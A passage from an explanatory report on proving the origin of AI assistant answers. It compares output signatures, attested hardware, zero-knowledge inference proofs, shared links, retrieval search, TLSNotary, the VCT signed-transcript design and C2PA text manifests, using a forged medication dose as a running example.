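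Theft of a signing key is harder to handle. Suppose a thief copies a key on June 10 and the provider finds out on June 20. Sharif's draft has the provider remove the key at once and publish a signed notice, after which software must reject everything signed with that key. This blocks the thief's forgeries, but it also invalidates an authentic answer from June 1. The provider can't tell people to accept signatures dated before June 10, because the thief can backdate forgeries.

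A trusted timestamp from June 1 would keep the older answer verifiable, because it would show that the signature existed before the theft. But someone has to request that timestamp at the time, and someone has to work out when the theft took place. Readers may also have to trust the provider's claim that there was a theft. A company embarrassed by a signed answer could discredit it by declaring the key stolen, though this would also discredit every other answer signed with that key.

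### Proving which model ran

So far, users have to trust the provider about which model produced an answer. Adding a hash of the weights to the signed data doesn't change this, because a dishonest provider can attach one model's hash to another model's answers. Signing the model file doesn't help either. The signing library that Google (2025) described lets people check that a model they download is the one its developer released, but not that a given answer came from that model.

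One stronger method uses attested hardware. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that shields its contents from the machine's owner. The chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. If that software includes the model and creates its own key for signing answers, a reader can trace an answer to the specific software that produced it. Guan suggests this combination for AEX.

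Attestation should need far less extra computing than a mathematical proof, because the hardware runs the model once, as it would anyway. Its drawbacks are mainly the trust it requires and the limited choice of equipment. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves the trust to the chip maker's keys, its firmware and its resistance to side channels (leaks through timing, for example). It also ties the provider to certain processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. If the model is closed, the reader also sees a hash of software she isn't allowed to inspect, so someone has to tell her what the hash stands for.

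The other method removes the need to trust either company. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, it computes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the reader verify that those weights produced the output without learning anything else about them. Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes its aims.

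Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes a test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. One Nvidia H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. This took 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor needs about 17 seconds to check it. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, compared with the roughly nine seconds FlashProve would need.

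A FlashProve proof covers less than these figures suggest. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, each proof by default checks only whether a single token was the model's most likely next choice. Assistants normally pick at random among several likely tokens, so an authentic answer often includes tokens that were not the most likely. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random choice itself, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. Each published commitment covers at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At the 24 windows per batch used in the speed test, that is about 16.5 million windows, which a popular assistant would use up quickly.

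Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the entire reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, which costs 6.4 cents at public prices. Proving a reply costs 41 to 50 times as much as producing it, depending on the model and length. The proof is also large, at 134.8 MiB, and is not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models and for auditors.

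Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the chip and with how many requests it handles at once. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve both prove a whole-number version of the model, which sometimes gives different results. Sable's version differed from the original on the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's differed at 6.8% in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The provider would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or some of its honest answers would have no valid proof.

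Song tries to avoid this by leaving the normal model unchanged and checking random samples of its computation, with a margin for rounding. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model by current standards, took 450 seconds of GPU time. Under the default settings, a provider can skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model. They would not catch one that changed "2 tablets" to "5 tablets", and Song says the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output.

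Sampling can be very fast if the provider is willing to reveal part of the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to a record of the computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only one path through the network, which the reader checks in about 12 milliseconds. An older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove an entire run of the same 7-billion-parameter model. But the faster proof includes the weights along the path, which a company with a secret model would not want to hand out with every answer.

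noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable, a start-up, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had made such proofs practical. Attestable's own technical post described the results as alpha and temporarily limited to 16,000 tokens and whole-number arithmetic.

Even a perfect proof of this kind would not replace a signature. Anyone can download Llama 4 Maverick, run it themselves and correctly prove that it produced a text, but that would not show that any company's service had sent the text.

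### Which signatures exist today

None of the large assistants appears to give its users a signature that outsiders can check. In March 2026 Sharif wrote that no production system signed each output in a way that tied it to a model version and its training data. EigenAI's signatures are consistent with this, since they contain a model's name but nothing about its training. In November Anthropic wrote that users cannot currently check that a response came from the model the developer names. FlashProve will not change this soon because, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

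EigenAI signs every response, but it is a service for developers. Its documentation uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as an example. The signature on such an answer comes from Eigen Labs, so it can't support the claim that ChatGPT or OpenAI said it.

Some large providers send signatures that people could easily mistake for proof of an answer's origin, but these are meant for the provider's own use. Anthropic's API attaches one to the blocks of reasoning that Claude produces before an answer. When a developer's program continues the conversation, it sends these blocks back, and Anthropic's servers use the signature to confirm that Claude wrote them and that nobody has edited them since. Google's Gemini API has "thought signatures", which the developer's program also returns so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning. Outsiders cannot check either kind of signature because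 no key is published, and the signatures relate to the reasoning, not to the answer that people quote.

OpenAI has gone further with web requests. Its ChatGPT agent, which visits websites on a user's behalf, signs each request using HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing web messages. OpenAI publishes the public key on its own site, so other websites can tell the agent from a program that uses its name. Guan considers this standard the closest relative of AEX. The signature covers a time limit and details of the request, such as the site's address. It proves the agent's identity to the website but doesn't authenticate what ChatGPT later tells the user.

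### Whether providers should sign everything

Supporters of universal signing argue that providers already have the keys and certificates they need, that a signature costs almost nothing, and that signing would let any reader check any answer. One popular theory of why providers still don't sign is that signed answers would be too easy to resell. A customer who pays a few cents for a contract review could resell it to a hundred others, who could confirm that it came from a good model and would not need to buy their own from the provider.

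A company that can sign its agent's web requests and publish the key for checking those signatures can use the same tools to sign its assistant's answers.

Signing every answer would take little computing power. A service that sends 3 billion answers a day has to sign about 35,000 a second. One ordinary processor core can make well over 10,000 Ed25519 signatures a second, so a handful of cores would be enough, compared with the many thousands of chips that run the models. The cost of the remaining work is harder to estimate. The provider has to guard keys on every system that sends answers, keep old keys available for years, respond to key thefts, and decide what to sign when a safety filter removes half of an answer that the user has already seen. It also has to offer a checking page that ordinary people understand. This is substantial work, but a company that runs a global chat service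 could probably do it.

The weakest premise in the case for signing is that it benefits readers. The signature is lost when someone pastes the text or posts a picture of it, which is how people share most answers. When the signature survives, it supports only some of the claims people make when they say "Claude told me this". Signing every answer by default could also expose users who never wanted proof of their conversations to exist.

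Still, a good argument for signing widely is that it would make a provider more believable when it denies producing a fake answer. For this, a signature only has to be available for every answer. The provider could create signatures on request from its own records, so users who don't want them wouldn't have to receive them.

The remaining explanation, the resale theory, is a guess about providers' motives with little evidence behind it. People can already pass answers on for free, and a signature adds value only for a recipient who doubts the sender. Most answers concern one person's contract or code and would be of little use to other people. Many customers pay a monthly fee or nothing, so the provider saves money when they reuse someone else's answer instead of asking the question themselves. Signing might increase sales if insurers or software buyers began to demand signed reviews from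 a particular model.

Anthropic's researchers seem to see that last possibility as a benefit. InternetUA quotes their example of a developer who says that a leading model has checked a software library for security holes, and they offer FlashProve as a way for the user to check this claim. If Anthropic feared the spread of credible answers, it would have had little reason to publish free code for making them. But publishing a research prototype is much easier than adding signatures to a product, so this doesn't settle what Anthropic would do with its own answers.

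More ordinary explanations fit the facts at least as well. Few customers may have asked for signatures. A signed answer is also better evidence against the company that sent it, and courts in Germany have already held companies responsible for what their systems wrote. And a user who asks 200 times for something outrageous would get it with the company's signature attached. No provider has said publicly which of these reasons, if any, was decisive.

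## Shared links, provider records and signed transcripts

Even without a signature, a reader can check a quoted answer against a record that the person quoting it doesn't control. The provider usually keeps such a record and already lets users share parts of it.

### What a shared link proves

When the patient sends her brother a link to her chat, his browser checks the certificate of Example AI's site as it would for any page, so he needs no special software. If the address is right, the words came from the company's servers, and his sister can't have made up the page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* offers links as a replacement for "the old and burdensome method of sharing screenshots" and says that a genuine one starts with chatgpt.com/share/.

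A link convinces only the people who open it. If the brother posts a screenshot of the page, his friends have to trust him again. If he forwards the link, each of them can check it, but only while it works and still shows the same thing. The three big assistants differ on this, according to OpenAI, Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* and Google:

| | ChatGPT (personal account) | Claude (public link) | Gemini |
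|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can share | The conversation or a single response | All messages so far | One question and its answer, or the whole chat |
| Uploaded files | Can appear | Left out | Images appear |
| Changes after sharing | The user can update the link | The user can update the snapshot | The page stays as it was |
| What ends the link | The user deletes the link, the conversation or the account | The user turns sharing off | Six months pass (the default), or the user deletes any part of the chat |

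Two people who open the same ChatGPT link on different days may read different conversations. In ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, users can also remove a link after sharing it, which removes the evidence. Readers can save a shared ChatGPT or Gemini chat to their own account by continuing it, and the copy stays there even if the link stops working. Claude's links are view-only, so readers can't do this.

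Outsiders often can't use links to check answers that people got at work. Only members of the same workspace can open a link from a ChatGPT business account. Claude's Team and Enterprise customers can't make public links, and even personal plans now default to inviting named people by email, as Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* explains. Google (2026) lets administrators allow public Gemini links, but the setting is off by default. Workspace links may also be less stable. In August 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* said that messages added after sharing would not appear automatically, but the company's newer general guidance warns that they can.

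The page also leaves out information that can shape the answer. Link viewers don't see a ChatGPT user's custom instructions. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among memory's possible sources, so an email the reader never sees could have changed the answer. OpenAI says old versions of custom instructions stay in the user's chat history after the user changes them, but the reader would have to rely on the user, whose honesty is in doubt, to show them.

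Claude's links hide attached files and, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, the raw data that Claude fetched from connected tools. This protects users' privacy but also lets them mislead readers. The patient could attach a forged leaflet that recommends 5 tablets, ask "What is the right dose?", and share Claude's answer, which repeats the leaflet's dose, without the leaflet. Similarly, if a Gemini chat used a Gem, a version of Gemini with custom instructions, the user decides whether the shared page includes those instructions, though it always shows the Gem's name.

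A reader can conclude from a working link that the provider has this exchange on record, but the answer may have depended on more than the visible question, the user may have asked more than once, and the page may contain something harmful.

### Searching the provider's past answers

If the user offers no link, the provider could search everything its assistant has written. To find an exact quotation, the provider stores a hash of each answer, then hashes the quoted text and looks for a match. This needs little storage. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a service that sends 3 billion answers a day would add about 2.9 terabytes of hashes a month. But the search fails if the user quoted only one paragraph of a longer answer or if a word processor changed the quotation marks.

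An approximate search tolerates such changes. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed one to catch people who use a second model to reword AI text so that detectors miss it. The provider converts each answer *i* into a list of numbers, **y**ᵢ, that represents its meaning. It does the same with the text in question, **y**′, and calculates

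score = the largest value, over all *i*, of (**y**′ · **y**ᵢ) / (|**y**′| |**y**ᵢ|)

The score is 1 for an identical text and usually lower for a reworded one. The provider chooses a threshold and reports a match if the score exceeds it. Krishna and colleagues also tried BM25, an older search method that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. They scored the best result by its word overlap with the text being checked. BM25 did better in most of their tests.

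They generated 300-token answers with three models, had a paraphrasing model rewrite them, and set the threshold so that 1% of human-written texts would match by mistake. With 3,000 stored answers per model, BM25 found all the unaltered answers and 96.2% to 97.8% of the most heavily rewritten answers to long-form questions. With 15 million stored texts, they found 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure had been 90.0% when that collection held a million texts.

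The search is less reliable on short texts. With 20 tokens, it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases, and results kept improving until about 50 tokens. Repeated paraphrasing also weakens the search. In tests described in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), five rounds cut its accuracy by 75%, though it was unclear how much of the original meaning had survived.

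These results are useful to a teacher who wants to know whether an AI wrote an essay, but less useful for checking a quotation, which can be forged by changing one word. Suppose the store contains "Take 2 tablets a day". The word-overlap score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The forgery "Take 5 tablets a day" shares four words with the original and scores 8/10, or 0.8. The honest paraphrase "Two tablets daily" shares one and scores 2/8, or 0.25. These sentences are far too short for the real system, but a long answer with one altered number would score even closer to 1. So the provider would have to show the reader the two texts side by side.

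A forger could also plant a match by asking the assistant to repeat a made-up answer, since the store would then contain it. A match can mislead even when nobody cheats. Krishna and colleagues point out that models sometimes reproduce famous human texts, such as the Gettysburg Address, and the search would then attribute these to the model. They suggest also searching the training data to catch such cases.

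The storage and computing needed for an approximate search look manageable. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing ChatGPT's answers would take 5 terabytes a month, based on 2 billion monthly visits and 500 tokens per visit. A laptop would take about 130 seconds to search a month of answers. At 3 billion answers a day, the same assumptions give about 225 terabytes a month, which a laptop would take over an hour and a half to search, but a provider can spread the work over many machines.

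Deciding who may search is harder, because every query reveals a little about what other users' conversations contain. The team would therefore admit only trusted people, such as teachers, limit how often they can search, and give them only yes-or-no answers. Under those rules, most people who see a doubtful screenshot couldn't run the check. The team also suggests that a provider could use a private store to prove its innocence in a lawsuit, though the other side would have to trust that the store was complete.

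### Bringing a witness into the connection

A user may want proof from a provider that won't help her. A saved TLS session isn't enough, because she holds the same secret keys as the server and could have written the answer herself. TLSNotary solves this by adding a witness who holds part of the user's keys. Privacy Stewards of Ethereum, a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation, develops the protocol, and TLSNotary's *Introduction* describes these steps:

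1. The user's computer and the witness jointly operate the user's end of the connection. They use multi-party computation, a technique that lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. The server sees an ordinary visitor.
2. The user chooses which parts of the exchange to reveal, and can hide the rest.
3. The witness confirms that the revealed parts match the session and uses the site's certificate to check which server sent them.

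In the earlier toy example, the server and the patient shared the secret 11, and each message carried a tag equal to its hash plus the secret. Now the patient holds only 4 of the 11, and the witness holds the other 7. The answer "Take 2 tablets a day" has the hash 17 and arrives with the tag 28. The patient has to commit to what she received before she and the witness combine their shares and check that 17 + 4 + 7 = 28. To pass off "Take 5 tablets a day", which has the hash 20, she would have needed the tag 20 + 11 = 31, which she couldn't work out while she knew only the 4.

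If the brother can be online when his sister asks her question, he can act as the witness and needs to trust nobody else. For everyone who can't be online then, a third party called a notary acts as the witness. The notary signs cryptographic commitments to the data and to the server's identity without seeing the conversation. The sister can keep this signed statement and later reveal parts of the exchange to anyone.

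Outsiders then have to trust the notary, because a notary and a user who worked together could invent a whole session. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) says mathematics can't remove this problem. A reader can reduce the risk by demanding statements from several independent notaries, so that a cheating user would have to corrupt most or all of them. Some projects also make notaries deposit money that they lose if they cheat. Splitting one notary's job among several parties would protect readers better still, but TLSNotary's developers consider it impractical for now.

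They also stress that nobody can add a witness after a session has ended. This matters less for AI assistants than for many other services, because the provider usually keeps the conversation. The patient can reopen her saved chat a week later with a notary present and prove that Example AI's site was still showing that answer. She can repeat this with each notary, whereas asking the question again might produce a different answer. The proof covers only what the site sent in the later session, so it doesn't independently establish when the assistant first gave the answer.

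For a public shared link, a copy in a web archive may be enough, and it is simpler than using TLSNotary. The archive connects to the provider itself, so people who trust the archive can rely on its copy after the user deletes the link. TLSNotary is most useful for private pages that an archive can't open.

The protocol supports only TLS 1.2, so it can't work with a site that accepts only the newer version 1.3. PSE's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, lists the work on TLS 1.3 as paused and progress towards the project's version 1.0 as 75% complete. The developers withdrew older versions because of a security flaw.

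They also offer a faster alternative in which the witness relays the encrypted traffic between the user and the server. The user then gives the witness a zero-knowledge proof that the revealed text matches that traffic. This method needs much less bandwidth, but TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* warns that an attacker could fool the witness by diverting its connection to a server that impersonates the real site.

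A notarised record may be incomplete, because the user can hide part of the exchange, such as a prompt that told the assistant what to say. The reader therefore has to consider what the hidden parts might contain.

### How VCT builds a signed transcript

VCT, the design by Xing and colleagues, needs the provider's cooperation but gives both sides a record that neither can quietly change. Its basic unit, called a node, is one link in the hash chain of questions and answers described earlier. Besides the text, each node records details of the model and its settings, information about any uploaded files, and the time:

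node hash = Hash(previous hash ‖ question ‖ answer ‖ model settings ‖ file information ‖ time)

The first node uses zeros in place of a previous hash. When a user edits a question or asks for a new answer, VCT keeps the old version and starts a new branch from the node before it.

A single chain can't cover several branches, so VCT combines them in a Merkle tree. A Merkle tree hashes values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. Each conversation has a tree built from the last hash of every branch, and the account has a tree built from the roots of all its conversations.

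The toy hash can show this. In the patient's first conversation, "Take 2 tablets a day" had the hash 17, and adding "Never" gave 15. Suppose she regenerates the second answer and gets "No". Its letters add up to 29, and 29 + 17 = 46, which leaves 13 after division by 33. Her conversation now has two branches, which end in 15 and 13. Joining them by the same doubling rule as before gives 2 × 15 + 13 = 43, which leaves 10. If her other three conversations have the roots 6, 24 and 8, the whole account looks like this:

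```
                  9                 account root
              /       \
            26         23
           /  \       /  \
         10    6    24    8         conversation roots
        /  \
      15    13                      ends of the two branches
```

She and Example AI both sign the account root, 9, and the time. If anyone later changes the first answer to 5 tablets, the root becomes 12 and the signatures no longer match it.

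The tree also keeps proofs short. To show that the conversation with root 10 belongs to the account, Example AI needs to supply only the 6 and the 23. Anyone can then calculate 2 × 10 + 6 = 26 and 2 × 26 + 23 = 75, which leaves 9. For an account with 100 conversations, a proof needs at most seven hashes.

For each new message, the server adds a node, calculates the new account root, signs it and sends the user's device the hashes it needs to check the change. The device stores only the last root that both sides signed. It calculates the new root from that one and the hashes, and signs if the result matches the server's. All of a user's devices derive the same signing key from her password and a secret that she copies from one device to the next, for instance with a QR code. The provider never holds this key, so it can't sign for her.

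### Deletion and inconsistent histories

When a user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces the conversation's root in the tree with a hash of the label DEL_SESSION, the old root and the time of deletion. The provider can erase the text, but the record still shows that the conversation existed and when the user deleted it.

A laptop could delete a conversation while a phone is adding to it, so VCT accepts a deletion only from a device that has the latest account root. Every other device must then record the deletion before it can add anything new. Ordinary messages are easier to combine, so if two devices continue the same conversation at once, VCT keeps both versions as branches.

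A dishonest server might show the phone one history and the laptop another. To catch this, the devices update from the server and then send each other their latest signed roots over an encrypted channel. If the roots differ, the server has given them inconsistent histories. The server signed each root, so the provider can't deny having approved both.

The server might also try to hide an omission by delivering the missing message later. Suppose the phone asks for updates at 10:00, and the newest state the server sends is from 9:30, leaving out a message the laptop sent at 9:50. If the server delivers that message at 11:00, the phone rejects it because it should have arrived with the 10:00 update.

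The evidence is less convincing to an outsider than to the user. As published, the auditor's procedure checks only that both records have valid signatures and that their roots differ. An honest provider would also fail this test, because every new message produces a new root that both sides sign. A user could submit Monday's root and Tuesday's root and accuse the provider of showing two histories. The auditor would also need proof that both devices had finished updating and that neither root was just an older version of the other.

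### Sharing an excerpt, and what the system costs

To share part of a conversation, the user picks the nodes she wants. The server proves to her device that they belong to the signed account, then copies them into a new chain. Both sides sign the end of that chain. The recipient recalculates it and checks the two signatures, without contacting the provider or seeing the rest of the account. The excerpt stays valid even if the user deletes the original conversation, so it is more durable than a shared link.

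Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on an ordinary laptop processor and ran each measurement 50 times. The prototype passed all their security tests, including those with altered and reordered excerpts. With almost no stored history and very short texts, adding a message, starting a branch or deleting a conversation took about 0.3 milliseconds. With 100 conversations it took about 7 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 18.5 milliseconds.

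They also tried more realistic texts, with about 4 KB in each question and 16 KB in each answer, or about 21 KB per node including file information. In an account with 20 conversations, ordinary updates took about 9 milliseconds, a merge took 58.3, and creating or checking an excerpt took about 1.5. These figures exclude network delays, disk access and the model's own work, but people who wait seconds for an answer wouldn't notice a few extra milliseconds.

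The hashes and signatures took up 20,896 bytes, or 0.9% of the 2.30 MB of text. This security data grows with the number of nodes and conversations but hardly at all with the length of the texts, so the percentage is higher when nodes are shorter. The 0.9% figure is for nodes of 21 KB, or roughly 3,500 words, which is a very long exchange. At a tenth of that length, the overhead would be about 9%. When each node held only about 41 bytes of text, the security data was three times as large as the text. The test didn't cover years of use, during which old signed roots would accumulate.

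### Whether VCT stops cherry-picking

VCT prevents users from sharing only part of an exchange, because a question and its answer belong to the same node. The patient can't share "Take 2 tablets a day" without her question, or cut "unless you have kidney disease" from the end of the answer. But if that warning came in reply to her next question, she can leave the whole node out. The excerpt's chain has no link to the nodes she didn't choose, so her brother can't tell how many exchanges she omitted. Xing and colleagues show that nobody can remove a node from an excerpt after both sides have signed it, but this doesn't stop the user from leaving nodes out before then.

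A reader could ask for more than an excerpt. VCT's sharing format doesn't offer this, but the user could hand over every branch of a conversation, or even every conversation in her account, along with the signed account root and the hashes needed to check them. How much this would reveal depends on how she made her selection:

| What the user did | Excerpt | Whole conversation | Whole account |
|---|---|---|---|
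| Cut a sentence from an answer | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Left out the next exchange | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Regenerated the answer 200 times | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Asked in 200 separate conversations | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| Asked once from each of 200 accounts | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Deleting the unwanted attempts wouldn't fully hide them from someone who sees the whole account, because each deleted conversation leaves a mark in the tree. But that person couldn't tell what the deleted conversations said, and few people would show a stranger every conversation they have had with an assistant.

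A provider could make excerpts more informative without exposing the hidden text by signing a short note with each one, such as "2 of 14 exchanges, 200 branches in this conversation, 312 conversations in this account". The reader would know that the user had regenerated answers many times, but not whether she had asked the same question in other conversations.

VCT's nodes also have no separate field for custom instructions or memory. A provider could add one, and the chain would protect it like the other fields. But a recipient needs every field of a node to recalculate its hash, so the excerpt would reveal the instructions or memory unless the node held only a hash of them.

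None of this helps against someone with several accounts, because each account has its own tree and root, and nothing in VCT connects them. If a user spread 200 attempts over 200 accounts, she could show a skeptic the complete record of the account where she got the answer she wanted. It would contain one question and one answer, and every signature would be valid.

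## Content Credentials for plain text

AEX and VCT exist only as prototypes, but one way of signing content is already widely used for pictures. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021, publishes a standard for attaching signed provenance information to files. In December 2025, version 2.3 added support for plain text. If Example AI adopted it, when the patient pasted her answer into a message, an invisible signed record would go with it.

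### What a manifest contains

C2PA calls the signed record a manifest and uses "Content Credential" as its everyday name. A manifest has three parts, according to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*. Assertions are statements about the content, for example that an AI model produced it or that someone resized it. The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each. The claim signature is the signer's digital signature on the claim.

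The toy numbers show why the record has these layers. Suppose Example AI makes two assertions about "Take 2 tablets a day". One records the text's hash, 17. The other reads "Made by AI", and its letters add up to 60, which leaves 27 after division by 33. To keep the sums short, let the first assertion's own hash be 17 as well. The claim joins the two by the usual doubling rule: 2 × 17 + 27 = 61, which leaves 28. Example AI signs the 28 with its private key, 7:

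28⁷ = 13,492,928,512, which leaves 19.

The brother's software cubes the 19 to get 6,859, which leaves 28, so the signature matches the claim. A forger who wants the text to say 5 tablets has to change one layer after another, and fails at each:

| What the forger changes | What the software finds |
|---|---|
| The text | The text's hash is 20, but the assertion says 17 |
| The text and the assertion | The assertions give 2 × 20 + 27 = 67, which leaves 1, but the claim says 28 |
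| The text, the assertion and the claim | The claim says 1, but the signature gives 28 |

The assertion that records the text's hash is a hard binding, an exact-hash link that fails if the covered content changes. C2PA also allows soft bindings, which use a watermark or an approximate fingerprint. A soft binding can help someone find a manifest that has been separated from its content.

### Whose signature counts

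A signature is useful only if the reader knows whose key made it. In AEX, each piece of checking software needs its own list of trusted issuers. C2PA instead maintains one shared list of certificate authorities that issue X.509 certificates to the makers of signing software and hardware. Since version 2.2, the list has applied only to certificates marked for signing claims, so a forger who registers examp1e-ai.com can't use that site's ordinary certificate to sign a trusted manifest.

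The program that checks a manifest is a validator. It has to answer four questions:

1. Does the signature match the claim?
2. Does the signer's certificate lead back to an authority on the trust list, and was it valid and unrevoked at the time of signing?
3. Do the assertions match the hashes in the claim?
4. Does the content match its hard binding?

The validator then shows the reader who signed and what the assertions contain. It doesn't check whether the assertions are true. The specification's guiding principles rule out "value judgments" about whether provenance information is good or bad. If Example AI's model recommended 5 tablets by mistake and the company signed that answer, the answer would still pass all four checks.

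The signer's name therefore matters more than anything in the assertions. A small photo-editing company with a certificate from a listed authority could sign "Take 5 tablets a day" with an assertion that Example AI wrote it, and the validator would find a valid signature from a trusted signer. The brother would have evidence only that the company attributed the text to Example AI. Some assertions are even weaker evidence, because the software gathered them while building the manifest and the signer doesn't present them as its own. To show that an answer came from ChatGPT, a manifest would need OpenAI's signature.

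A Content Credential would also need to cover more than the answer for readers to know what the user asked. The standard lets companies add their own kinds of assertion without C2PA's approval, so a provider could include the question or a hash of it, but doesn't have to. Later software can remove an assertion, for instance to protect the user's privacy, but the new claim must include a notice of the removal. VCT's excerpts have no such notice.

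C2PA handles old signatures better than Sharif's draft. A manifest can include a trusted timestamp, and C2PA keeps a second trust list for the authorities behind timestamp services. A validator can then confirm years later that the company signed while its certificate was still valid. If the signer was offline and couldn't get a timestamp, C2PA's implementation guidance allows later software to add one, but this proves only that the manifest existed by the later date.

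### When someone edits the content

Each tool that changes a file can add a new manifest and keep the earlier ones. Suppose a health app runs on Example AI's model and shortens the model's answers. Example AI signs the original answer, and the app signs the shortened version, which includes a reference to the original's manifest.

A validator can compare only the newest manifest with the text, because the older one describes text that has since been changed. The brother can verify that Example AI signed something and that the app signed what he is reading. As with AEX's receipts for rewritten output, he can't tell what the app changed unless he also has the original answer.

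In a PDF, a manifest can cover the whole document or a single image or passage within it. A lawyer's report could in principle quote an assistant's answer and attach the provider's manifest to that passage alone, with a separate manifest for the report. Word documents are ZIP archives, and the standard covers them by hashing each file inside the archive. Plain text has no such separate parts, so C2PA had to look for another place to put the manifest.

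### Turning a manifest into invisible characters

C2PA found the space in Unicode, the standard that gives a number to every character computers use. Unicode includes 256 variation selectors, which have no shape of their own. A selector follows another character and specifies which form of it to show, such as a not-equals sign with a vertical slash instead of a slanted one, or the emoji version of a symbol. Software that doesn't support that form ignores the selector and shows the ordinary character.

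A byte also has 256 possible values, so each byte of a manifest can become one selector. The first 16 values use selectors FE00 to FE0F (in hexadecimal), and the other 240 use E0100 to E01EF. For example, the letter C is stored as byte 67. Subtracting the first 16 values leaves 51, which is 33 in hexadecimal, so the C becomes selector E0133. This adds one invisible character to the text.

The manifest goes inside a wrapper that helps software recognise it. According to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the wrapper comes at the end of the text and starts with another invisible character, a zero-width no-break space. Selectors then encode, in order, "C2PATXT" and a zero byte, a version number, the manifest's length and the manifest itself. Encypher sells signing services and says it wrote C2PA's text specification,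 so it knows the format well but has a commercial interest in it.

A text may contain only one wrapper. If the patient pastes two signed answers into the same note, a validator reports an error even if both manifests are intact. She would need software that removes both wrappers and signs the combined note with a new manifest.

### Which characters the hash covers

The hard binding can't cover the wrapper because the wrapper contains the manifest, which contains the hash. Adding the hash would change the text and make the hash wrong. To avoid this in version 2.4 of the standard, the software removes the wrapper, puts the remaining text into a standard form called NFC, and hashes the result, according to the documentation of a software library, *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*.

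The manifest also records which part of the stored text the hash leaves out, which creates a second circularity. The manifest includes the wrapper's length, but filling in the hash and the signature can change that length, because some selectors take up more space than others. The format's padding rule can keep the length constant while the software fills in the final values.

NFC is necessary because Unicode often has two ways to write the same letter. Suppose the assistant answers in French, "Prenez 2 comprimés par jour". The é can be a single character, which takes two bytes in UTF-8, or an e followed by a separate accent, which takes three. Both versions look the same on the screen, but their SHA-256 hashes are unrelated. If a messaging app switched from one to the other, a copy with the same wording would fail the check. Converting the text to NFC before hashing turns both into the single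 character.

The rule allows few other changes. NFC doesn't turn curly quotation marks into straight ones or remove extra spaces, so straightening a quotation mark or adding a space would break the binding. It would be hard to loosen the rule much without allowing changes that matter, since a decimal point or a minus sign can be the difference between a safe dose and a dangerous one.

### How much a manifest adds to a short answer

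A selector from the first group takes three bytes in UTF-8, and one from the second group takes four. If all byte values are equally common in a manifest, the average is

(16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256 = 3.9375 bytes per byte of manifest.

A 4,000-byte manifest therefore adds 15,750 bytes of invisible text, plus a few dozen for the rest of the wrapper. The answer "Take 2 tablets a day" is 20 bytes long, so the proof would be nearly 800 times as long. Even for a 500-word answer of roughly 3,000 bytes, the proof would be about five times as long as the answer.

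Fifteen kilobytes is a small fraction of the size of an ordinary photograph, and the extra data wouldn't noticeably slow the patient's phone or the network. But the message now contains more than 4,000 characters, of which she can see only 20. Any software that counts, stores or displays text one character at a time also has to process the hidden characters, and some software wasn't built to handle them.

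Most of the space is due to the choice of characters. Base64, a common way of writing binary data with ordinary letters and digits, would need only 5,336 bytes for the same manifest, about a third as many. But the reader would see a block of more than 5,000 meaningless characters under her answer.

### The two visible methods

Version 2.4 includes two methods that accept this drawback, in places where people either don't see the block or don't mind it.

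| Method | Where the manifest goes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | In the head of a web page, which browsers don't display | Web pages |
| Structured text | In a comment or a header block, between lines that mark its beginning and end | Program code, configuration files, XML |
| Unstructured text | In invisible selectors at the end | Plain text with nowhere else to put it |

With HTML, the publisher can embed the whole manifest in the page as Base64 or link to a copy elsewhere. Encypher's documentation marks the link as preferred. A link keeps the page small, but the proof then depends on the copy staying online. The structured method offers the same choice.

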